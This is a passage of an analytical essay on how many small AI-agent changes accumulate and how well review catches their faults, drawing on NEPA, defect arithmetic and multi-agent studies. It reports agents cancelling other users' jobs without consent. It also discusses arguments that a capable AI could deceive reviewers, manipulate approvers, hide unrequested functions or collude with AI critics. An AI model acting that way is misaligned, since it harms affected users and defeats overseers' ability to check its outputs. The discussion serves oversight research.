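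Agencies often followed the rule poorly. The 1997 handbook describes a study of 89 environmental assessments, the shorter kind of review, from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies were then preparing about 45,000 of these assessments a year, compared with 450 full impact statements.

The rule no longer applies. The Council repealed the definition in 2020 and restored cumulative effects to the regulations in 2022. After an order from President Trump, it withdrew all its National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*. The Act remains in force, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The Department of the Interior dropped its requirement to analyse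 cumulative impacts in February 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cut back its cumulative reviews in response to a 2025 Supreme Court decision, as Anchondo and Farah (2026) reported in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*.

The law professor Dan Farber writes in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that he considers NEPA dramatically weakened. Supporters of the changes say the old reviews had become so long that they blocked useful projects.

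Both sides' concerns apply to software. If nobody adds up the changes, the company may miss the bank's deadline. But if every agent had to study the other 999 changes before making its own, it would get little other work done. The handbook's advice was to start from the resource people want to protect, not from each project. For the payroll company, that would mean measuring how long the nightly run takes and setting an alarm to go off well before the four hours of slack are used up.

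### The arithmetic of 1,000 changes

Suppose that each of n changes has a probability p of introducing a serious defect, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious defect is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a company makes 1,000 changes in a year and each independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one such defect is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A reviewer who approves each change will be right 99.9% of the time, but the company will probably still end the year with a serious defect. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, it would need to reduce the risk per change to about one in 100,000.

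Interactions grow faster than the number of changes. The number of pairs among n changes is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 499,500 for 1,000 changes. Even if only one pair in a million clashes seriously, there is about a 39% chance of at least one clash. If the agents make 2,000 changes instead, the expected number of defects from single changes doubles, from one to two, but the expected number of clashes quadruples, from about 0.5 to 2.

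Most pairs of changes in real software never interact, and good design can keep it that way. If the company divides its software into ten isolated parts with 100 changes in each, only 49,500 pairs can interact.

The assumption that defects are independent is doubtful when one AI model writes all the changes. In an extreme case, the only risk is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model has a blind spot that spoils every change it makes. The expected number of defects is still one, but the company has a 99.9% chance of getting none and a 0.1% chance of getting 1,000. If it tested 500 of the changes and found no problem, it could be fairly confident about the rest, which it could not be if the defects were independent.

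### Faster code, then more complicated code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares changes in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adopters started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the study period ran to August 2025.

In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain had disappeared after two months, but the code remained harder to maintain. After adoption, warnings from an automatic checking tool were 30% higher on average, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand was 42% higher.

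The extra warnings seem to come mostly from there being more code. Larger projects have more warnings, and once He and colleagues allowed for size, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings. But complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects of the same size, which suggests that the tool's code was itself more complicated.

He and colleagues also found that projects added fewer lines after their warnings and code complexity had risen. The rise in complexity was too small to explain on its own why the speed gain vanished, since complexity would have had to increase by about 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers probably also became frustrated and used the tool less. If so, the complexity remained after much of the use that caused it had stopped.

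The study doesn't show who used Cursor or how much, because its evidence of adoption was a settings file in each project. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, so a company with mandatory reviews might do better. The tools have also improved a lot since then. The study is still better evidence about accumulation than studies of single changes, because every contribution can look acceptable on its own while the project as a whole becomes harder to work on.

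### A limit on each author

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each author to two new papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

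A thin paper does little harm by itself. It takes a moderator a few minutes to screen and gives readers one more title to skip. But the same moderators have to screen all the papers, so when many thin ones arrive, a good one may wait longer or get less attention.

arXiv's cap limits how many papers each contributor can submit, but not the total. About 21,000 people posting two papers each would produce 42,000 in a month. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had risen in October to 42,152, then a record. One month is too short to judge the policy. The total might have been even higher without it, and AI may not account for all of the growth. The Decoder reported on an earlier, more selective measure, in which arXiv tightened moderation of computer science review and position papers, using peer review as a filter, but left the rules for ordinary research papers unchanged.

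### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

People who post papers to arXiv mostly work separately. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that divide up a single task can also produce a poor joint result. It gave the same task to either one agent or a team of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

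One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

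Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a developer can't infer how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team behaved on another task.

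Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder on a team had one module to write, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Single agents' advantage averaged 24 points across the models, and about 4 points remained after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. However, the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's result, which could have biased the labels. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

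This finding complicates the case for bounded processes. When each agent keeps to its assigned module, a fault in the combined program may lie outside every agent's scope, though Srinivasan and colleagues agree that such restraint is often sensible. Having the agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file.

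### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each worked for a different person but shared something scarce. They compared these groups with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings were:

| Shared resource | Separate agents that could communicate | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy tested |
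|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent and displaced patients both rebooked in time) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

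The computing budget was too small for everyone's jobs, so someone had to decide which ones to drop. Larger groups were worse at this. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Larger groups also wasted more of the budget on jobs that never finished. When the agents couldn't communicate, Opus 5 groups achieved 7% of the possible value.

These comparisons favour the coordinator, which has all the information in one place. Paliskara and colleagues also designed the scenarios so that requests would conflict. But the remedies suggest that the agents could have done better. In the clinic, they often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Firmer instructions about booking were enough to put the group ahead of the coordinator. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget,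 and telling the agents the order of priority helped with the merge queue. For group orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. A company can make these changes for its own agents, but there may be nobody with the authority to make them when the agents belong to strangers.

### Contributions that offset or repair one another

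Small errors add up to less when they go in different directions, because they largely cancel. Suppose the 1,000 changes that each round a worker's pay by one cent were equally likely to round it up or down. The total error would typically be about 30 cents a week instead of $10. This is another reason to worry about using one model for everything, since its errors are more likely to go in the same direction.

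Variety among agents can help for a similar reason. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose resource A, chose resource B, or waited. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The agents in each group saw either one shared number or nine different ones. For one model, about 73% of all choices were A either way, but a group couldn't finish its jobs if everyone in it chose A. With different numbers, the choices within groups were mixed enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job.

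Later contributions can also repair earlier ones. If agents introduce a defects a month, and developers and agents together fix a fraction r of the existing defects each month, the number of defects levels off at

a/r

If 10 new defects appear each month and developers fix 20% of the open ones, the total settles at 50. If they fix only 5%, it settles at 200. This assumes that people keep working on old defects, but Liu and colleagues' data on AI-written code suggest that developers either fix a problem fairly soon or leave it alone. If they never fix 23% of new defects, the company gains about 28 lasting defects a year and the total never levels off. Fixing new defects faster would not be enough, because someone would still have to go back and fix the old ones.

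Sometimes an agent improves the total by undoing work that someone else wanted. In the computing-budget experiment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the budget was overcommitted and some jobs had to be cut. A company that looked only at the total would miss the harm to the users whose jobs were cut.

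### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without an AI takeover or any single transformative advance.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even over institutions that care little about them. An organisation that replaces people with a cheaper and better AI system has a good reason to do so, and competitors who refuse may fail. But each replacement slightly reduces how much the institution depends on people. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, a government that came to rely on taxes from automated companies would have less reason to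 listen to workers who wanted to limit automation.

This is Kahn's argument on a much larger scale. The residents of Ithaca could still have campaigned for a new railway, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose the influence they would need to reverse the decision. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds a threshold, in which small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

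One objection to the argument, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people steadily lose power. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could reduce spending, cause unrest and lead voters to demand restrictions, any of which might slow AI development. A slowdown would give people more time but would not by itself restore influence they had already lost.

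Another objection is that machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries while ordinary people there gained political power. But displaced farm workers found other jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI systems eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers won't have that option, so the precedent is weaker than it looks.

People could also use AI to protect their interests. An honest and capable assistant could warn its user that a series of convenient choices was leading to an outcome the user would not want, and could help large groups agree on a response. This seems to me the strongest reply, since the argument depends on failures of coordination. But it requires assistants that consider the total effect as well as the task in front of them, and the agents in *Worse Together* often failed to do so even with sixteen users and one budget.

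## What a review of outputs would have to catch

The payroll company's best chance to prevent five years of underpayment was to examine the script after the agent stopped and before the first payday. Output review means any check of an artifact, by people or machines, between its production and its use. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the agent was trying to do, because a back door lets intruders in whether the agent planned it or copied it by accident.

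A payroll script can be wrong in ways that need different checks. A programmer who confirms that the code follows the company's pay rules still doesn't know whether those rules are lawful or whether the bank will accept the payments in time.

### Eight things that can be wrong

| What can be wrong | Example from the payroll script | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The output does not meet the request | The company asked for overtime at 1.5 times normal pay and the script pays 1.25 | Visible in the artifact, read beside the request |
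| The request is wrong | The company asked for overtime after 40 hours a week, but its contracts promise it after eight hours a day | Needs knowledge of the context |
| It has functions nobody asked for | The script emails every payslip to an outside address | Visible in the artifact |
| It misbehaves only in rare conditions | Overtime that runs past midnight | Visible in principle, but often noticed only in use |
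| Other people can use it to do harm | The script writes everyone's bank details to a folder that all staff can open | Needs knowledge of the context |
| It affects the reviewer's own judgment | A note about successful tests persuades the manager to stop spot-checking payslips | Shows only in use, in what the manager does next |
| It interacts badly with other systems | A budgeting tool reads the script's figures and understates labour costs | Needs knowledge of the context, and shows only in use if the other system comes later |
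| Its effects cannot be undone | Night workers have already gone without the missing money | Needs knowledge of the context |

The rows overlap, and the overtime fault belongs to several of them. Suppose the faulty line counts minutes after midnight towards the next day, where they no longer qualify as overtime. Anyone who opens the script can see that line, but they can recognize the mistake only if they know that the company runs a night shift and that its overtime belongs to the day the shift began. A payroll clerk who knows this may not read code, and an outside programmer may not know about the night shift, so either could approve the script in good faith.

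Someone who reads only the artifact has the best chance of catching functions that the company didn't request. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can find them in every possible program, but the company can reject any script that its programmer can't follow. An agent trying to hide a function would presumably disguise it as something the company had requested.

Irreversible effects are a reason to check an output more carefully for faults, more than a fault in themselves. A company can correct a wrong logo on a payslip the day after the script prints it, but a review has to catch a script that would mistakenly send the wages abroad before it runs, because finding the mistake afterwards would be too late.

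The effect on the reviewer's judgment is the most awkward row, because every other check depends on that judgment. A second reviewer who never sees the agent's note would help with the payroll script. Protecting a reviewer's judgment is harder when the artifact itself is an argument or a piece of advice, because the reviewer has to read it.

### Drexler's case for overseen design

Drexler argues that people can safely use design and planning systems far more capable than themselves. In the arrangement he describes, a conversational system works out what the client wants, and another component turns that into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that pass AI-supported screening and a comparison with rival designs may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

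He sees human oversight here as a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. To support it, he proposes models that predict human approval and disapproval. Developers could train these on news, history, fiction and law, and invite the public to look for difficult cases that the models get wrong. During design, such a model could flag concerns the client forgot to mention, include features people normally expect and drop options with predictably bad side effects.

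Asking questions about a request would address errors and omissions in it, which nobody can detect by reading code alone. A model that knew how payroll systems usually fail might well have asked the clerk whether any shifts ran past midnight, and the answer would have prevented five years of underpaying the night workers.

Drexler would also have AI critics look for failure modes and perverse consequences, report them to users and regulators, and keep monitoring the product in use. For very broad goals, he would avoid a single plan. Curing cancer, he argues, involves many research and clinical tasks, and law and institutional rules already require human oversight of the riskiest, such as experiments on living subjects. This partly addresses Wei Dai's example of a planner that wrote one plan and sent it straight to other machines, but only if people keep dividing the work this way when a single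 plan would be quicker.

### Advice that nobody has to accept

A design that needs approval gives its designer a possible reason to manipulate the person who approves it. Drexler's remedy is to change what the adviser optimizes. Let A(x) be the probability that the client accepts advice x, and V(x) the value of the result if they do. If rejected advice is worth nothing, an adviser that optimizes for results maximizes

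A(x) × V(x)

and gains from raising A(x) by any means available. An adviser that optimizes for results on the condition that the client accepts maximizes V(x) alone.

Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 if accepted and the client accepts it half the time, while an oversold plan is worth 7 if accepted and the client accepts it 90% of the time. The adviser that optimizes for results prefers the oversold plan because its expected value is 6.3, compared with 5 for the honest plan. The conditional adviser compares only what the plans are worth if accepted, so it prefers the honest plan, by 10 to 7, and has no incentive to get the client to sign.

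This neatly solves the problem it addresses, but it doesn't remove every reason to influence the client. If a plan works better when the client believes in it, V(x) still rewards text that inspires more confidence than the plan deserves. The adviser's estimate of V(x) can also be wrong, and the client may have no better estimate.

Drexler worries about competition. If developers succeed by attracting users, the appealing advisers will survive, but they may not be accurate, just as news that maximizes attention is often false. Selection between products then puts A(x) back into the objective, even if no developer wrote it there.

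He also warns that effective oversight is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", because systems that give people what they think they want can still harm those people. He compares such systems to foods that companies design to stimulate appetite regardless of health. An approval model trained on people's reactions would presumably approve of such food too. Part of the trouble with the payroll script is that the manager who approves it loses nothing when the night workers are underpaid.

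Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority over strategic decisions by choosing from menus of AI-generated options. Under time pressure, he writes, they could scan the menu and make a quick gut choice. A person would still formally be in charge, but would be relying on the system for nearly everything on the menu.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this kind of oversight fails for the outputs that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he claims that humans cannot check any "pivotal output", meaning one powerful enough to save the world, for instance by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI.

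The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI more capable than people in some field will consider options that people would not think of.
2. Its outputs have their real effects only after passing through a world that people understand incompletely.
3. A plan that people could not have made themselves works because of something the AI knows and they don't.
4. So people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.
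5. If the AI wants to deceive them, it can choose a plan that looks good to them.

Yudkowsky compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who receive the correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they haven't discovered.

Yudkowsky does not think AI critics solve the problem of catching harmful designs. If a designer and a critic were capable enough to verify each other's commitments, they could agree to share the gains from a harmful design that the critic lets through. He grants that human-level intelligences couldn't verify commitments in this way, so this version of the worry applies only to later systems. In a simpler version, the design contains code that will visibly reward the critic. Drexler replies to the general worry about collusion by saying that deceptive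 collusion among problem-solving systems needs "peculiar and fragile preconditions".

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called the claim that the outputs can't be checked probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain.

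Yudkowsky sets the standard too high in part of his argument. Nobody can work out all the effects of helping an old lady across the road, and a reviewer only needs to rule out the terrible ones. The air conditioner would also seem less mysterious if its recipients could ask questions, learn some physics from the answers and build a small one first. But step 5 is a serious problem for this reply, because if the designer is choosing the plan to get past the reviewer, the terrible effects will be in whatever part the reviewer understands least, and the designer's explanations may be deceptive too.

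### Finding and checking

Christiano's view fits a lot of ordinary experience. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the examples of sudoku, where a finished grid takes moments to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write and a visitor minutes to try out. The second example is weaker because the visitor can see that photographs load but can't tell whether the site leaks passwords.

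People often support the general claim with an analogy from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether the two classes are the same, a question known as the P versus NP problem. Most experts believe they differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

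Even if P and NP differ, the analogy proves less than it seems to, because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore doesn't show how many real tasks have solutions that are easy to check. Checking can also be the harder part, as in the halting problem, where it is easy to write a program that halts but hard to check whether a given program does.

The producer can often make checking easier by supplying evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product would struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the recipient can confirm this quickly. Similarly, the company can ask for a payroll script with an explanation of each rule.

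Evidence of this kind works better for showing that a fault exists than for showing that none does. One time sheet can prove that the script underpays somebody, but the claim that it never underpays anybody covers every possible time sheet. If a shift can start and end at any minute of the day, one shift has about 2 million possible combinations of start and end times, and a week of five shifts has about 4 × 10^31.

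AI critics can help with review because, as Jan Leike points out in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a person can judge whether a reported bug is real far more easily than they can find it in a large body of code. A critic's report is therefore useful even if nobody trusts the critic. When a critic reports nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, because the code may be sound or the critic may have missed something. How often reviewers and critics find such faults is an empirical question.

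### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implied that finding an answer to 3-SAT can be much harder than checking one, which takes only one pass through the conditions. ETH is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP (Beame, 2024, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*). The refutation of ETH in October 2026 leaves P versus NP open, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than any polynomial.

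OpenAI's algorithm is of this kind. According to Computational Complexity, the exponent in its running time grows like

n × log log n / √(log n)

where n is the number of variables. Ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. Checking an answer remains enormously faster than finding one by this method.

The refutation weakens the argument from expert confidence. Researchers had relied on ETH since 1999, largely because nobody had found an algorithm that broke it. The belief that P and NP differ has much more support, but it also rests partly on a similar failure to find an algorithm. People who base a safety argument on a large and permanent gap between finding and checking should therefore be somewhat less sure of that gap than they were a year ago.

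The refutation was also an AI output that people had to review, and its history gives support to both sides of the debate about checking. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the argument, so its logic was not in doubt for long, but understanding it took more work. Xu Yue reported in *OpenAI Used AI to Refute a Foundational Assumption of Computer Science* (China Science Daily, 2026) that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. The outside experts produced a clearer version before publication, and they planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. The listing for Anthropic's separate refutation is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

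Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the result within days, and Cook (2026) described a still simpler one about a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Yudkowsky claims in his list that if people can fully understand an AI's action sequence in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. That looks wrong for mathematics, where people are coming to understand a proof that had eluded them for 27 years. But a proof has no side effects that could make it false, so this success doesn't carry over to plans whose value depends on what happens in the world.

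Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out that the proof checker Lean may verify the wrong theorem if somebody mistranslated the intended one into Lean. In this case Szeider read the formal statement and found that it expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. That check required a person who knew what theorem was intended.

### Wentworth's objections

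The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks Christiano's optimism about checking is badly mistaken. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers the objects around the house, such as the keyboard, the flip-flops and the refrigerator. Wentworth expects that research into almost any of them would reveal flaws that make life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice the flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. People who delegate safety research to AI systems would have the same problem, since they don't fully understand what they want from it.

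The discussion under the post adds several cases that match rows of the table:

- A shopper wants the refrigerator that best serves their own long-term values. They couldn't verify even a formal proof that one model is best, because they can't tell whether it describes their values correctly. This is the problem of the wrong request.
- A developer receives a large piece of code from a contractor. Writing down precisely what the code should do, so that a tool can verify it, can take as much work as writing the code.
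- A company has 100 people working on a product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. It fails at launch, and the person who built one connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether the connector was to blame.

One reply is that buyers do much better with a shop-bought refrigerator than with one they built themselves. Checking can be difficult and still be easier than producing, and for most purposes a buyer only needs to find something good enough. This seems to me a sufficient answer for refrigerators, but it is less reassuring for safety research, because an undetected flaw in the design of a powerful AI system might do far more harm than a refrigerator that wastes some electricity. Wentworth still thinks there is a significant probability that people will successfully hand over most safety research to AI, but doesn't expect that to be the usual result.

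Christiano and Wentworth disagree less than they suggest. Christiano's position is strong where someone can state the request precisely and the producer can supply evidence. Wentworth's examples mostly involve requests and contexts that the buyer understands poorly, and in those cases a more capable producer does not make the buyer better at checking.

### When the output is correct

So far, review has meant looking for something wrong. An output can also be dangerous because it is right.

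On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

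Much of the cryptography in use depends on problems whose answers are much harder to find than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Confirming its factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Anyone who finds a faster way to do such a calculation has a correct result, and may also be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

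It can be very easy to check that an output is correct. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a full attack, like the one on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A criminal would want the same code that convinces the reviewer. Subtler improvements, such as the AES result, are harder to check.

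Anthropic published the July attacks because they did not affect any system in use. In December the two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings and reported them to the US government. They also said they would add safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Such secrecy makes misuse harder, but it also prevents most independent cryptographers from checking the work.

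A review of outputs cannot hide the fact that the weaknesses exist. That fact takes very few bits to express, and it gives other researchers, including hostile ones, a good reason to search. It also began to have effects before anyone published a method. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

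The case for looking for such weaknesses is still strong. If they have always existed, somebody else could find them, and the companies argue that early discovery gives defenders time. Green had also argued in July, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already moving to post-quantum methods, unless AI broke those methods too.

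New cryptography protects only what people send after they adopt it, so if the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who recorded private messages years ago may eventually be able to read them. The payroll script's connection to the bank may also depend on one of the weakened methods. A reviewer who read every line of the script on the day the agent wrote it could have found and corrected the overtime fault, but could not have known about the weakness in the connection.

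## How well people check complex software and engineering designs

A programmer who read every line of the payroll script might still have missed the overtime fault. Ordinary review records can't show how likely that was, because they list only the faults the reviewer found. To estimate how many faults reviewers miss, some researchers count those that turn up later, in testing or in use. Others give reviewers a program with known faults and see which ones they report.

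### Inspections at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, a 1976 paper by the IBM engineer Michael Fagan, describes a formal way to find errors before anyone runs a program. A team of about four people, including the designer, the coder and a tester, studies the material individually and then meets. One of them explains the program in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, records each error and stops the team from discussing how to fix it. Whoever wrote the material then corrects it, and the moderator checks that every recorded error has been fixed. If the corrections change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

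Fagan measured the success of an inspection as

errors found by the inspection / errors in the product before the inspection

In 1975, the insurance company Aetna tried design and code inspections on a business program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Later testing found another eight per 1,000, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more. The inspections had therefore found about 82% of the known errors. In a systems program, inspections found roughly two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

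These rates are high, but they are percentages of the errors that somebody eventually noticed. The overtime fault would not have counted, since nobody noticed it in five years. If Aetna's program had contained another ten hidden errors per 1,000 statements, the inspections would have found 38 of 56, or 68%. Fagan also cautioned that IBM's figures did not represent every situation.

If a review team usually finds half the errors in a program and reports ten, about ten more probably remain. A long list of corrected errors is therefore a reason to check the program further, even though it can seem like proof of a thorough review.

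### Reading the code or running it

An experiment using programs with known faults avoids the problem of hidden faults. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985, published as a journal article in 1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students check small programs. The four programs contained 34 faults in all: nine in a text formatter, six in a plotting routine, seven in a set of list-handling tools and twelve in a database program. The original programmers had made most of these faults, and the researchers added others.

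Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole and compared it with the specification. They did not run the program.
- In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code, ran the program and looked for wrong results.
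- In structural testing, they used the code to choose inputs that would run every statement at least once. They received the specification only afterwards, to judge the results.

Among the professionals, code reading found 16 percentage points more of each program's faults than the two kinds of testing did on average, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22 points. It did so even though the professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. Functional testing found 11 points more than structural testing.

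The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both beat structural testing. In the other group, the three methods did not differ reliably. The detection rate also depended on the kind of program. The professionals found the largest share of faults in the list-handling tools and the smallest in the database program, so a detection rate from one program does not reliably predict the rate for another.

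Reading and testing also found different faults. Readers caught more interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers caught more control faults, which send the program down the wrong path. This suggests using both reading and functional testing on the payroll script. Structural testing would have been a weak safeguard, because an ordinary week of time sheets could run every line of the script, including the faulty one, even if no shift earned overtime after midnight.

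Basili and Selby asked the professionals to estimate what share of the faults they had found. Readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. An accurate estimate helps a company decide whether to check a script again. But all the faults in the experiment were in the code, so the results don't show how well readers notice a mistake in the request itself.

### Looking for security flaws

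Security faults are harder to catch, because the program usually does what its users want and fails only when somebody attacks it. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three well-known types. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist.

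One response is to use several reviewers. If each has a probability q of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all k of them miss it is

(1 − q)^k

With q = 0.4, one reviewer misses the flaw 60% of the time, and three reviewers all miss it about 22% of the time. The improvement depends on the reviewers missing different things. If three outside programmers review the payroll script and none knows that the company has a night shift, all three are likely to miss the overtime fault.

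Reviewers also miss flaws because they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed roughly 180 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focused on in a review, only nine mentioned security, but when asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. Some of the 111 may have meant it and thought of other things first, but self-reports are weak evidence of what reviewers actually check.

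A reminder helps only some reviewers. In an online experiment with 146 participants, many developers who had overlooked a flaw in the handling of users' input found it after a warning that it was there, but sixty still could not. A checklist item for "overtime after midnight" would have helped the payroll reviewer in the same way, but only if someone had thought to include it and the reviewer could follow the relevant code.

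The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet connections, shows how much can depend on one missed check. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message and request it back. The server did not check the message length that the sender stated, so someone who overstated it received other data from the server's memory, which could include secrets. The flaw affected a large number of servers between 2012 and 2014. The repair added the missing check, and Charoenwet and colleagues cite an argument that reviewers could have prevented the episode by noticing its absence.

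Charoenwet and colleagues searched 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and the programming language PHP for concerns about coding weaknesses that can lead to security problems. Reviewers raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. Yet memory errors and poor resource management made up only 4–9% of these concerns, compared with 17–29% of the projects' known vulnerabilities.

This gap could arise even if reviewers did not neglect those categories. Known vulnerabilities are the ones that got past review, so they would be expected to include whatever reviewers find hardest to see. It is more worrying that developers often left a weakness unfixed after a reviewer raised it. They tried to fix it in about 40% of cases. In another 30–36% they acknowledged it without fixing it in that change, and in 6–9% they eventually merged the change with the discussion unresolved.

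### What everyday review mostly finds

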